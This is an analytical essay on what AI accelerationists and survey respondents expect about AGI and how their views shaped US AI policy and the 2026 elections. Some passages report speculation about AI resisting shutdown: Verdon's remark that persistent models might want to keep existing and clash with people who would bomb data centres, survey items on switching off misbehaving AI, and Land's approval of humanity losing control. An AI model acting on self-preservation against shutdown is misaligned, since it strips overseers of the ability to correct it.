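For the next few years he expects "a bit of an S-curve", in which growth slows because the world can build only so many reactors to power GPUs. Physics-based computers, such as Extropic's, would then start the next growth period. He also expects AI to close much of the gap in energy efficiency with the human brain over the next decade. Neither remark gives a date for AGI, a term he dislikes. The S-curve doesn't contradict the exponential of 2023, because successive S-curves can add up to an exponential.

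Verdon seems much more inclined to expect a decisive transition when he talks about power. In 2026 he called a large gap in AI capabilities the greatest danger, because whoever is ahead could predict and control everyone else. He said Anthropic seemed to be "on the edge" of creating a "singleton AI", meaning one with no serious rival. If he is right, an irreversible shift could come quite soon, even though the technology improves smoothly.

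In 2023 he refused to give a p(doom), saying that the world is too chaotic for such estimates and that anyone who could make them would be rich from trading shares. In the same interview, though, he said that an AI monopoly was much more likely than a disaster like the one in *The Terminator*, and that physics makes a better future more probable. His objection to estimating p(doom) should apply to these forecasts too.

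By 2026 he was saying that AI could turn hostile if it acquired a lasting existence. Current models have little interest in their own survival, he said, because they start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down. Models that lasted might want to keep existing, and people who called for bombing data centres could then provoke a war with them. Many AI safety advocates would agree that an AI may come to resist people who want to switch it off, but they see this as a reason to keep the ability to do so.

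### Investors and officials

Andreessen describes AI as a tool. In a June 2023 essay, he wrote that it was no more likely to come alive than a toaster, and he treats the idea that it might decide to kill people as a mistake about what kind of thing it is. In a January 2026 interview for his firm's podcast, he called AI the biggest technological revolution of his lifetime, comparable to electricity and the steam engine.

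Before steam and the inventions around it, incomes per person in Britain had barely risen for centuries. Afterwards they rose by about 1% a year, but this change took several generations. Andreessen could therefore expect a change as large as the Industrial Revolution without expecting it to be sudden, and his case for speed doesn't require a date for AGI.

Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports that Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, declared on 9 August 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong". OpenAI had released GPT-5 two days earlier, and many users found it a smaller step than they had hoped. Sacks said the doomers had predicted that one model would improve itself and leave the rest behind. Instead, he said, the best models had similar scores, their makers kept overtaking one another, and each model was becoming good at different things.

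The economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted the post in *David Sacks is correct* (2025) and agreed that GPT-5 was good but pointed away from the extreme scenarios. Sacks had added that models couldn't set their own goals and still needed people to prompt them and check their work, so he thought predictions of mass unemployment were "as overhyped as AGI itself". He considered an alliance of companies and the state the most likely dystopia, which is close to Verdon's fear.

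Similar scores in 2025 show that no company had begun a rapid takeoff by then. But people who expect a takeoff think it will start when AI can do most of the work of AI research, and they would expect rivals to perform similarly until that point. A takeoff also doesn't need a single winner, since five companies could all speed up at once. Axios noted that early leaders in technology can lose to newcomers, as search companies did when Google arrived. But Google then dominated the market, so healthy competition at one moment doesn't guarantee it later.

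Sacks acknowledged that the situation "could change", and to some extent it has. Verdon told Hsu that Anthropic and the government would not have clashed in June 2026 if OpenAI and xAI had also had models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. On his account, Anthropic had a lead that mattered to national policy less than a year after Sacks's post.

By 2026 Sacks had left his White House post and was talking mainly about danger. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon but that there was "very little evidence" of an imminent catastrophe. In September, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". The next month Bill Gates warned that AI could kill a billion people. Terzo (2026), in *Silicon Valley Investor David Sacks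 Torched Bill Gates Over His Claim*, presents Sacks's reply as questioning whether regulation could work at all.

Sacks now accepts that a particular model can be seriously dangerous, which he didn't mention in the 2025 post, but he still rejects the larger warnings. His 2026 remarks don't make clear whether he has changed his mind about when AGI will come. Even if regulation couldn't stop a disaster, that wouldn't be evidence that the disaster is unlikely.

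Sriram Krishnan, then a senior White House adviser on AI, went further than Sacks in August 2025. He wrote on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". If "imminent" meant within six months, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence for his claim, because it showed roughly what OpenAI could release at the time. But it was very weak evidence about whether AGI would arrive by 2028 or 2030, because one disappointing model doesn't rule out better ones, and GPT-5 was still far more capable than GPT-4 had been at its release in 2023.

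Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist who hosts the All-In podcast with Sacks, has a very different forecast. In Benzinga's *Chamath Palihapitiya Says AI May Have Entered a Recursive Self-Improvement Loop* (2026), he suggests that AI may already be helping to build better AI in a self-reinforcing cycle, and predicts that the next 18 months "will be wild". Three weeks later, both men warned against restrictions. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reports that Sacks feared voluntary standards would become compulsory and hurt open models, while Palihapitiya feared that investment would leave the United States. Neither argument depends on how soon AGI arrives, which helps explain how they can agree.

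### Mechanize's founders

In 2025, while still at Epoch AI, Erdil and Matthew Barnett debated their forecasts. Erdil expected AGI in 30 years or more (roughly 2055 or later), and Barnett expected it in 10 to 15 years (roughly 2035 to 2040). They also discussed why people should think about economic forces and many separate AI agents instead of a single AGI that brings either utopia or doom.

Erdil gives a late date, but the change he describes is unusually large. In "Explosive Growth from AI Automation" (2023), he and his later co-founder Besiroglu examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster than it does now. Extra machines add less and less to output only while people are needed to use them. If machines could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more workers, which would in turn produce more output. At 30% a year, the economy would double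 in under three years, compared with more than twenty at 3%. They considered such growth plausible but warned against being confident about it.

He thinks AGI will take decades because AI still lacks many abilities that people take for granted, and because past progress has relied on enormous increases in computing power. At the rate Aschenbrenner estimates, the computing power used for training grows a thousandfold in six years and a millionfold in twelve, and no economy could pay for that for long. This is a strong argument that the growth must slow down, but companies might be able to afford enough computing power for AGI before it does, and better methods could reduce the amount required.

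These estimates also predate most of Mechanize's work. An advertisement accompanying Hsu's episode describes the leading laboratories as Mechanize's customers and credits the company with contributing to a breakthrough in coding. If AI can now do much more of a programmer's job than Erdil expected in 2025, that would be a reason to bring his date forward. But the advertisement also offers $300,000 a year to people who can design puzzles that language models can't yet solve, so the company evidently still finds gaps in the models' abilities.

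The three founders criticised Yudkowsky and Soares in "Unfalsifiable Stories of Doom" (2025), complaining, like Andreessen, that nobody can test the prediction of human extinction. They differ from Andreessen in expecting machines to do all human work eventually.

### Those who expect superintelligence

Aschenbrenner forecasts automated AI research and a decisive military lead, which together amount to a decisive transition. He thinks alignment is solvable, but that a rushed attempt at it during the year or so of fastest progress could fail disastrously.

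Sam Altman isn't an e/acc, but he runs a laboratory that has pushed AI forward quickly, and his wording on AGI changed considerably within a year. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. By August he was saying that the term wasn't useful, according to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*.

In between, Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was already past the event horizon and that the takeoff had started. Verdon used the event horizon image a year later. Both men use it to say that the change will feel smooth, but Altman also means that there is no way back. According to Fortune (2025), he meant that researchers were using AI to build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", not that AI could yet improve itself unaided. Scientists had told him that they were two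 or three times as productive as before, and he wondered what would happen if they could do ten years of research in a year, or in a month.

Altman seems to have stopped using the word "AGI", but he still seems to expect a decisive transition soon. In October 2025 he announced that OpenAI aimed to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and at a summit in India in February 2026 he said that early versions of superintelligence might be a couple of years away. He has publicly taken the danger seriously for longer than most. In February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

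Vitalik Buterin has come to expect superintelligence sooner. In "My techno-optimism" (2023) he treated it mainly as a possibility that his plan for defensive technology didn't yet cover. In the follow-up of January 2025 he thought it quite possible that AGI would arrive in three years and superintelligence three years later. He added the emergency brake on computing hardware partly because defensive technologies might not be ready in six years. He has put his p(doom) at about 10%.

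Richard Sutton expects digital minds or enhanced humans to succeed today's humans and warmly welcomes the prospect, but he isn't sure that it is close. In talks over the years he has given a 25% chance that people will understand intelligence well enough to build it at a human level by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. He doesn't think today's language models are the way to do it. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that they imitate what people say, have no real goals and don't learn from experience, which even a squirrel does.

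Nick Land's only precise date for the transition was 2012, implied by the shrinking gaps between the dates listed in "Meltdown", and it was wrong. He still writes with urgency but no longer gives a date. His 2017 essay begins by telling readers to decide quickly what they think about accelerationism, because the time available for deciding anything is shrinking. He doesn't count humanity's loss of control as a catastrophe.

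### How far can anyone trust these forecasts?

Nearly everyone discussed here has something to gain from what other people believe about AI, but their incentives sometimes conflict. A company that wants investors' money has a reason to tell them that AI will soon transform everything, and a reason to tell legislators that it is only software. An official who opposes regulation benefits if people think AGI is far away. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) records that Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen's firm before he went to the White House. That firm invests in AI companies, and the government he then advised was trying to leave them alone, but this doesn't make him wrong about AGI.

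Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more weight. Erdil and Barnett were about to start a company that aims to automate all work, and a 30-year forecast is unlikely to excite investors. Altman's 2015 warning is better evidence of what he believes than his confidence in January 2025, when OpenAI needed vast sums for data centres. Aschenbrenner has put money behind his forecast through his fund, which suggests he means it, but a fund that bets on AI can profit from demand for chips and electricity even if superintelligence never comes.

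Verdon predicted that computers based on physics would follow GPUs, but added, "Obviously, I'm biased here." His prediction is almost exactly what Extropic's investors hope for, so it needs support from someone who doesn't own part of the company.

His posts as Beff Jezos are also hard to take as evidence of what he expects, because he created the character to have an effect. He told the makers of the documentary that social media pushes opinions towards two extremes, so he had deliberately taken the position opposite to the prevailing one, whatever his own opinions were. He called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character" and said that he could send out a hundred tweets a day, while nobody would read a long and careful one. The two long interviews are better evidence, since he gave them two and a half years apart and said in both that there will be no overnight leap.

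Verdon believes in hyperstition, the idea that predictions can help bring about what they predict. This gives him a reason to sound more confident than the evidence allows, even in a long interview. He says that Extropic's technology would not exist if he hadn't been a "slightly insane" optimist at the start. When he says that progress is inevitable, he may be making a prediction or encouraging his listeners, and he probably wouldn't see much difference between the two.

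In the table below, a dash means that the person's statements described here give no clear answer.

| Person and date of statements | How large? | When? | How sudden? | How dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdon, 2023 and 2026 | Intelligence far beyond the human level, spreading into space | — | Smooth, with no overnight leap | Gives no number; fears an AI monopoly most |
| Andreessen, 2023 and 2026 | Like electricity or the steam engine | — | — | Dismisses the idea that AI will kill people |
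| Sacks, 2025 and 2026 | Strong but ordinary progress | Called AGI overhyped in 2025 | Saw no rapid takeoff in 2025 | Serious cyber risk, little evidence of catastrophe |
| Krishnan, 2025 | — | AGI not imminent | — | — |
| Erdil, 2023 and 2025 | Perhaps tenfold faster economic growth | AGI in 30 years or more | — | Rejects the case for near-certain doom |
| Barnett, 2025 | Automation of all work | AGI in 10 to 15 years | — | Rejects the case for near-certain doom |
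| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence and a decisive military lead | AGI around 2027 | About a year | Serious, but alignment is solvable |
| Buterin, 2023 and 2025 | AI could become the dominant species | Possibly AGI by 2028 and superintelligence by 2031 | A few years | About 10% |
| Sutton, various talks and 2025 | Digital minds or enhanced humans succeed people | Even chance of human-level AI by 2040 | — | Doesn't regard succession as a catastrophe |
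| Land, 1994 and 2017 | The end of human control | No date since 2012 passed | A runaway process | Expects humanity to lose control, and approves |
| Altman, 2015 to 2026 | Superintelligence | Early versions possibly by about 2028 | Already under way, but gradual | Has warned of extinction |

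## Do people who expect rapid change want AI to go faster?

A dozen well-known accelerationists may not be typical of everyone who wants faster AI. To find out whether people in general want speed because they expect a decisive transition, researchers have to ask each person what they expect and how fast AI should go, and compare the answers. Few surveys have done this. Their results suggest that people who want AI soon tend to think it will be easy to control, but it is much less clear whether they also expect a sudden transformation.

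### AI researchers in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is the largest survey to ask both whether people expect rapid change and whether they want AI to go faster. Its lead author, Katja Grace, doubts that e/acc exists. In October 2023, the researchers emailed people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered most of them $50 to take part. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

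The researchers surveyed chose which speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. They were told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which rules out beating China as a reason to go faster. About 16% chose "much faster", 23% "somewhat faster", 27% the current speed, 30% "somewhat slower" and 5% "much slower". Slightly more researchers therefore wanted to speed up than to slow down, and only about a fifth wanted a drastic change in either direction. The "current speed" was that of 2023, so someone who was content with it then might want a slowdown now.

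In the same survey, researchers' forecasts depended partly on how the question was asked. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116. Researchers who had to name a year for a given probability put the even chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, while those who had to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

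Grace and colleagues report preferred speeds separately from forecasts, so their results don't show whether the researchers who expected such machines early were the ones who wanted faster progress. Overall, about 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were likelier than bad ones, but only 38% wanted faster progress. If the people who answered each question were typical of the whole sample, at least 30% of the researchers were optimists who didn't want to speed up.

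The totals don't show whether people who want faster progress also accept a serious danger. About 42% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, below 5%, but that group could include everyone who wanted faster progress or leave out many of them.

The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026) still takes its figures for AI researchers from the 2023 survey. Those figures are probably out of date, because researchers' forecasts can change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave an even chance of machines doing every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

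### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) compared people's beliefs about AI with how soon they want AGI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Respondents chose among four positions on AGI: never build it, build it "eventually, but not soon", build it soon but not as fast as possible, or develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. They also rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

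The answers fell into two loose clusters. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that the risk of catastrophe is overstated, and they tended to want AGI sooner. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives such as self-preservation, and they wanted more caution. On whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, those who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and those who wanted it never built averaged 1.8.

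This resembles Andreessen's position much more than Land's. Someone who sees AI as a tool can want it quickly for the same reasons they would want any other useful product. But Field didn't ask when respondents expected AGI or how suddenly they thought it would change the world. A person who sees AI as a tool can still expect it to transform the economy within five years.

Field's closest measure of whether people expect rapid change was their agreement with the statement that existing methods can produce AGI. AI safety researchers gave it an average rating of 3.57, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. Although the safety researchers agreed most strongly, most of them wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon". However, there were at most ten people in this group, and Field had recruited most of them through a single fellowship that includes AI safety research.

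Field suspects that much of the scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the subject. In the survey, 63% of respondents knew little or nothing of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the term better were less likely to think that others overstate the risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. It may also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to learn the vocabulary. When Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random, including part of Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", their opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support Field's explanation.

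Wanting AGI soon also had no obvious link to contempt for safety work. Only 17% of respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and people in industry were the least likely to agree.

### Sceptics, worriers and a standing panel

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and the two groups still disagreed after weeks of structured argument.

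However, the sceptics, like the worried group, thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful work by 2100. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) adds that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. The two groups disagreed largely about how soon and how abruptly trouble would come. Because the study was about risk, it can't show which group would have preferred faster progress.

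The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 with what had happened by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists did about equally well on 38 questions, but both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the specialists expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035, but it did so in July 2025.

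Since 2025 the institute has also regularly surveyed a panel of over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those of AI company heads.

The panel's best-known number, 23% for rapid progress by 2030, was misleading at first. Gizmodo reported it as the probability experts gave to that outcome. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had asked what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway, would have answered 20%. The institute then corrected its wording.

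By spring 2026 the experts expected more change from AI than they had in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% chance that it would have an even bigger effect, comparable to farming or even to the rise of humans. The public expected less change and was less hopeful. About 58% of experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

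Experts as a group expect more change than the public and feel better about it, but that doesn't mean the experts who expect the most change are the most hopeful or want to hurry. The institute's published highlights include no question about how fast AI should go, but they do include forecasts for two futures. In one, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the other it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work. The table combines the experts' median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

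| Forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2100 that AI causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| American life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI for 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

These experts think rapid progress is both more dangerous and more useful, and it isn't obvious from their estimates whether it would be better overall. An extra 8% chance of losing at least a tenth of 8.2 billion people is an expected loss of at least 66 million lives. Saving 1.15 million lives a year from the three diseases would take 57 years to offset that loss. However, the gains would include other diseases, and far more than a tenth of people could die. The two futures also differ in how capable AI becomes by 2030, whereas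 an accelerationist might say that the same AI is coming anyway and should come sooner.

### The public

American voters are much less keen to speed up AI than AI researchers are. In a YouGov poll of about 1,000 voters for the AI Policy Institute in July 2023, three months before the researchers' survey, 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The institute campaigns for regulation, and the poll's wording differed from the researchers' question, but the gap between 8% and the researchers' 38% is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

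The public and AI experts are closer on regulation. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 58% of American adults and 56% of AI experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public, so people can evidently be hopeful about AI without opposing regulation.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) examined which Americans want AI slowed down. Respondents rated three statements from 1 to 7: that they support public campaigns to slow AI, that they support regulation that slows it, and, to catch people who agree with whatever they read, that they oppose such regulation. As in Field's survey, people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to want it slowed. Those who trusted AI companies were less likely to want this.

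### Why one scale misleads

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue against sorting everyone along a line between two camps, such as the line from doomer to accelerationist that Field's two clusters could suggest. They mainly discuss a different pair, people who work on present harms such as biased software and people who work on extinction risk. But they also list e/acc, d/acc, open-source developers, investors and security professionals among many other groups, and say they know of no attempt to map the whole field.

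People disagree on a series of questions, including whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether anyone can steer a technology, whether AI companies have too much power, and whether open models will be dangerous. Even with yes-or-no answers, those four questions allow 16 combinations. A single score would group an open-source developer who expects slow progress with a China hawk who expects superintelligence by 2030, because both want AI to go faster.

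Field's results are compatible with this. Field linked two beliefs if their correlation was at least 0.25, and when a correlation is that weak, many people hold one belief without the other. Bristow and colleagues also warn that sorting people into sides can be self-fulfilling, as people adopt the rest of their side's opinions and stop listening to the other side.

### What executives write

Where nobody has run a survey, researchers can study what people publish. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, analysed 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 by seven AI executives and investors, two each, including Andreessen, Altman and Amodei. The "doctrine" is excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. Pérez-Urbina labelled sentences that express or contradict it, gave the more important kinds double weight, and adjusted for length. Each text then gets two scores:

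adherence = pro − anti

balance = smaller of the two / (pro + anti)

A text with 10 points for the doctrine and 5 against has an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33. A balance of 0 is completely one-sided, and 0.5 is even.

Andreessen's two essays were extreme and one-sided in favour, while Amodei's remarks at the 2023 AI Safety Summit leaned strongly the other way. Ten of the 14 texts combined a near-utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. In 13 texts the author acknowledged a risk and then managed it, justified it or explained it away. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto, in which he acknowledged none.

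This is useful evidence of what powerful people choose to say in public and how that changed after ChatGPT, but it is weak evidence of what they believe. Pérez-Urbina says that the scores don't measure belief and that an author may have adapted to a different audience. Amodei, for example, was speaking at a summit about safety. The selection also leaves out Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, because neither had published a suitable text.

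The scoring has another problem as a way to identify accelerationists. Acknowledging a risk counts as one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical remedy counts as two points in favour. An alignment researcher who wrote that AI could escape human control and that better technical methods might prevent it would be scored as a believer in techno-supremacy.

### What a survey of accelerationists would have to ask

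None of these surveys asked people whether they call themselves accelerationists, so none of them can show what e/accs as a group expect. One that did would need at least these questions:

1. Do you call yourself an accelerationist, and do you mean it seriously?
2. When will AI be able to do nearly all intellectual work better than people?
3. How much faster will technology advance in the two years after that?
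4. How likely is AI to cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control?
5. Should AI worldwide go faster, slower or at its present speed? What if only your own country's speed could change?
6. Would your answer change if you learned that AI will never matter more than electricity? What if you learned that superintelligence is three years away?

The last question is about people's reasons for wanting faster AI, which their answers to the other questions can't establish, even taken together. A person might expect superintelligence in 2029 but want faster AI only to get better medicines. That person would still want speed after learning that AI was an ordinary technology, while someone hoping for the singularity might lose interest.

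The wording of the second question can move the answer by decades. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey with 1,026 responses and a 25% response rate, used a simple form suited to people who aren't used to probabilities. It asked whether AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, then asked those who said yes to choose a period, from under a year to over 20 years.

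Finding the right respondents would be harder than writing the questions, because there is no list of accelerationists. Recruiting through profiles that include "e/acc" would miss people who want faster AI development but have never used the label. A good survey would include both groups and compare them. It would also have to account for joke answers, because the movement started as an attempt to troll effective altruists. Paying respondents for accurate forecasts about the next year or two would give them some reason to answer seriously.

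## What have accelerationists done with political influence?

No one has surveyed accelerationists about what they expect from AI, but since the 2024 election some of them have made American AI policy or paid for campaigns about it. Those decisions are evidence of what they expect only if someone with different expectations would probably have decided otherwise.

### Investors in government

In December 2024 Donald Trump chose David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks had helped Trump raise money from technology donors, partly by hosting an event at his San Francisco home (Fortune, 2024). Sriram Krishnan, from Andreessen's firm, joined Sacks. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) reports that almost all of the first 13 members Trump named to his science council in March 2026 were current or former heads of big technology companies.

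The administration began by removing rules. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would drop another Biden rule, which limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. Its reason, quoted by Just Security, was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

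The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with over 90 measures to speed up innovation, build data centres and power stations, and sell American AI abroad. The plan promises an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance "all at once", but it contains no forecast of AGI. It presents AI as a race with China, in which the country with the most widely used technology will set the world's standards. It also includes measures AI safety advocates asked for, such as research into how models work, tests for national security risks, and checks on people who order synthetic DNA.

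All this is close to Andreessen's view of AI as a new steam engine. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* likewise describes the administration's earlier policy as treating AI as a "powerful general purpose technology".

The Trump administration's chip policy is better evidence of whether it expects a long commercial contest or a decisive transition, because the two expectations lead to different choices. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Sacks had long argued that such sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That argument makes sense if AI is a long contest for customers. Someone who expected superintelligence within a few years, and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive military lead, would be very unlikely to sell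 the chips to a rival.

Some critics see a very different belief behind these policies. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, describes a "cult of AI" whose members expect superintelligence to solve humanity's problems and eventually succeed humanity. She thinks they now hold power and are using it to dismantle the institutions that keep other people safe. Her main example is Elon Musk, who predicted in early 2026 that AI would be smarter than all of humanity combined within five years. Her description fits Musk but fits Sacks poorly, since he called AGI overhyped while running the policy.

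Trump says that cutting rules brought "tremendous technological growth and economic investment in AI". Investment did grow enormously, but it is hard to tell how much the repeal of Biden's 2023 order added, because investment was already rising fast under Biden and the order had mostly required companies to report what they were doing.

### Overriding the states

With few federal rules left, the main legal limits on AI developers came from the states. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some of their federal broadband money.

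The same month, New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for small companies. This argument is awkward for people who quote Hayek on how little the centre knows, or who want society to keep its variance high, because fifty states with different laws are about as close as a country gets to an experiment in regulation. The best reply is that companies usually sell one model everywhere, so the strictest large state in effect sets the rules for the rest. But that is an argument for replacing state laws with federal rules, and an override without those rules would leave a gap.

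The White House has not been consistent about this either. Semafor reported in May 2026 that OpenAI was seeking state-level regulation with the White House's permission. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council took over the administration's effort to override state laws, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

### Leading the Future

The industry fought state rules mainly through Leading the Future, a super PAC that started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited money on American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), AI super PACs with this aim also set out to punish lawmakers who push for state rules.

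Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. Andreessen and Brockman funded the same campaign, although Andreessen compares AI to electricity and Brockman's company plans to build a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If nine in ten investors who expect an ordinary technology opposed state AI rules, and so did nine in ten who expect superintelligence, an investor's opposition would be no evidence of which one that investor expects.

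A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that the money not go to elections. So people who expect very powerful AI soon funded both sides.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in a safely Democratic district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him in the June primary, where he came second. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and Arizona Capitol Times (2026) puts total spending by three AI-focused groups on his side at nearly $19 million.

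Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores and he lost, but it is unclear what the group gained. Bores had about twice as much AI money behind him as against him, so money may not have decided the race. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores said afterwards that the result showed an issue people had seen as minor was at the forefront of politics. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a complete success or failure.

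After that, the networks became more cautious. They had put $50.7 million into the primaries, but Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One of the few exceptions was the South Carolina Senate race, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican, Darline Graham. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

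By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates the network had backed had won their primaries. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that such figures mislead because super PACs often spread modest sums over races their favoured candidates are going to win anyway, which rewards friends and improves the super PACs' records. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves, had a 91% success rate, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

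*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the two industries together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. They spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Most of the money came from the cryptocurrency industry, so these totals are weaker evidence about AI.

Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. That may be too strong. Most Republicans whom either AI network had backed in the closest races lost, but Democrats won control of Congress, so AI may have had little to do with those losses. Still, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping the Democrats. Sam Altman had already said in October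 that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The backlash was largely about what the industry was already doing, such as building data centres, which affect electricity bills and water supplies whether or not superintelligence ever arrives. After years of arguing with people who fear human extinction from AI, accelerationists lost votes to people who opposed having a data centre nearby.

### The order that Trump postponed

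Meanwhile, the administration's policy had begun to change. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company limited its release. The White House drafted an executive order under which developers could let the government test their most capable models up to 90 days before giving them to other partners. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured voluntary testing, according to Fortune (2026).

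Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with AI executives around him, but called off the ceremony a few hours before. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, had spoken to him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who called the order "just something doomers wanted", and concludes that "for now, the accelerationists have won out". Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

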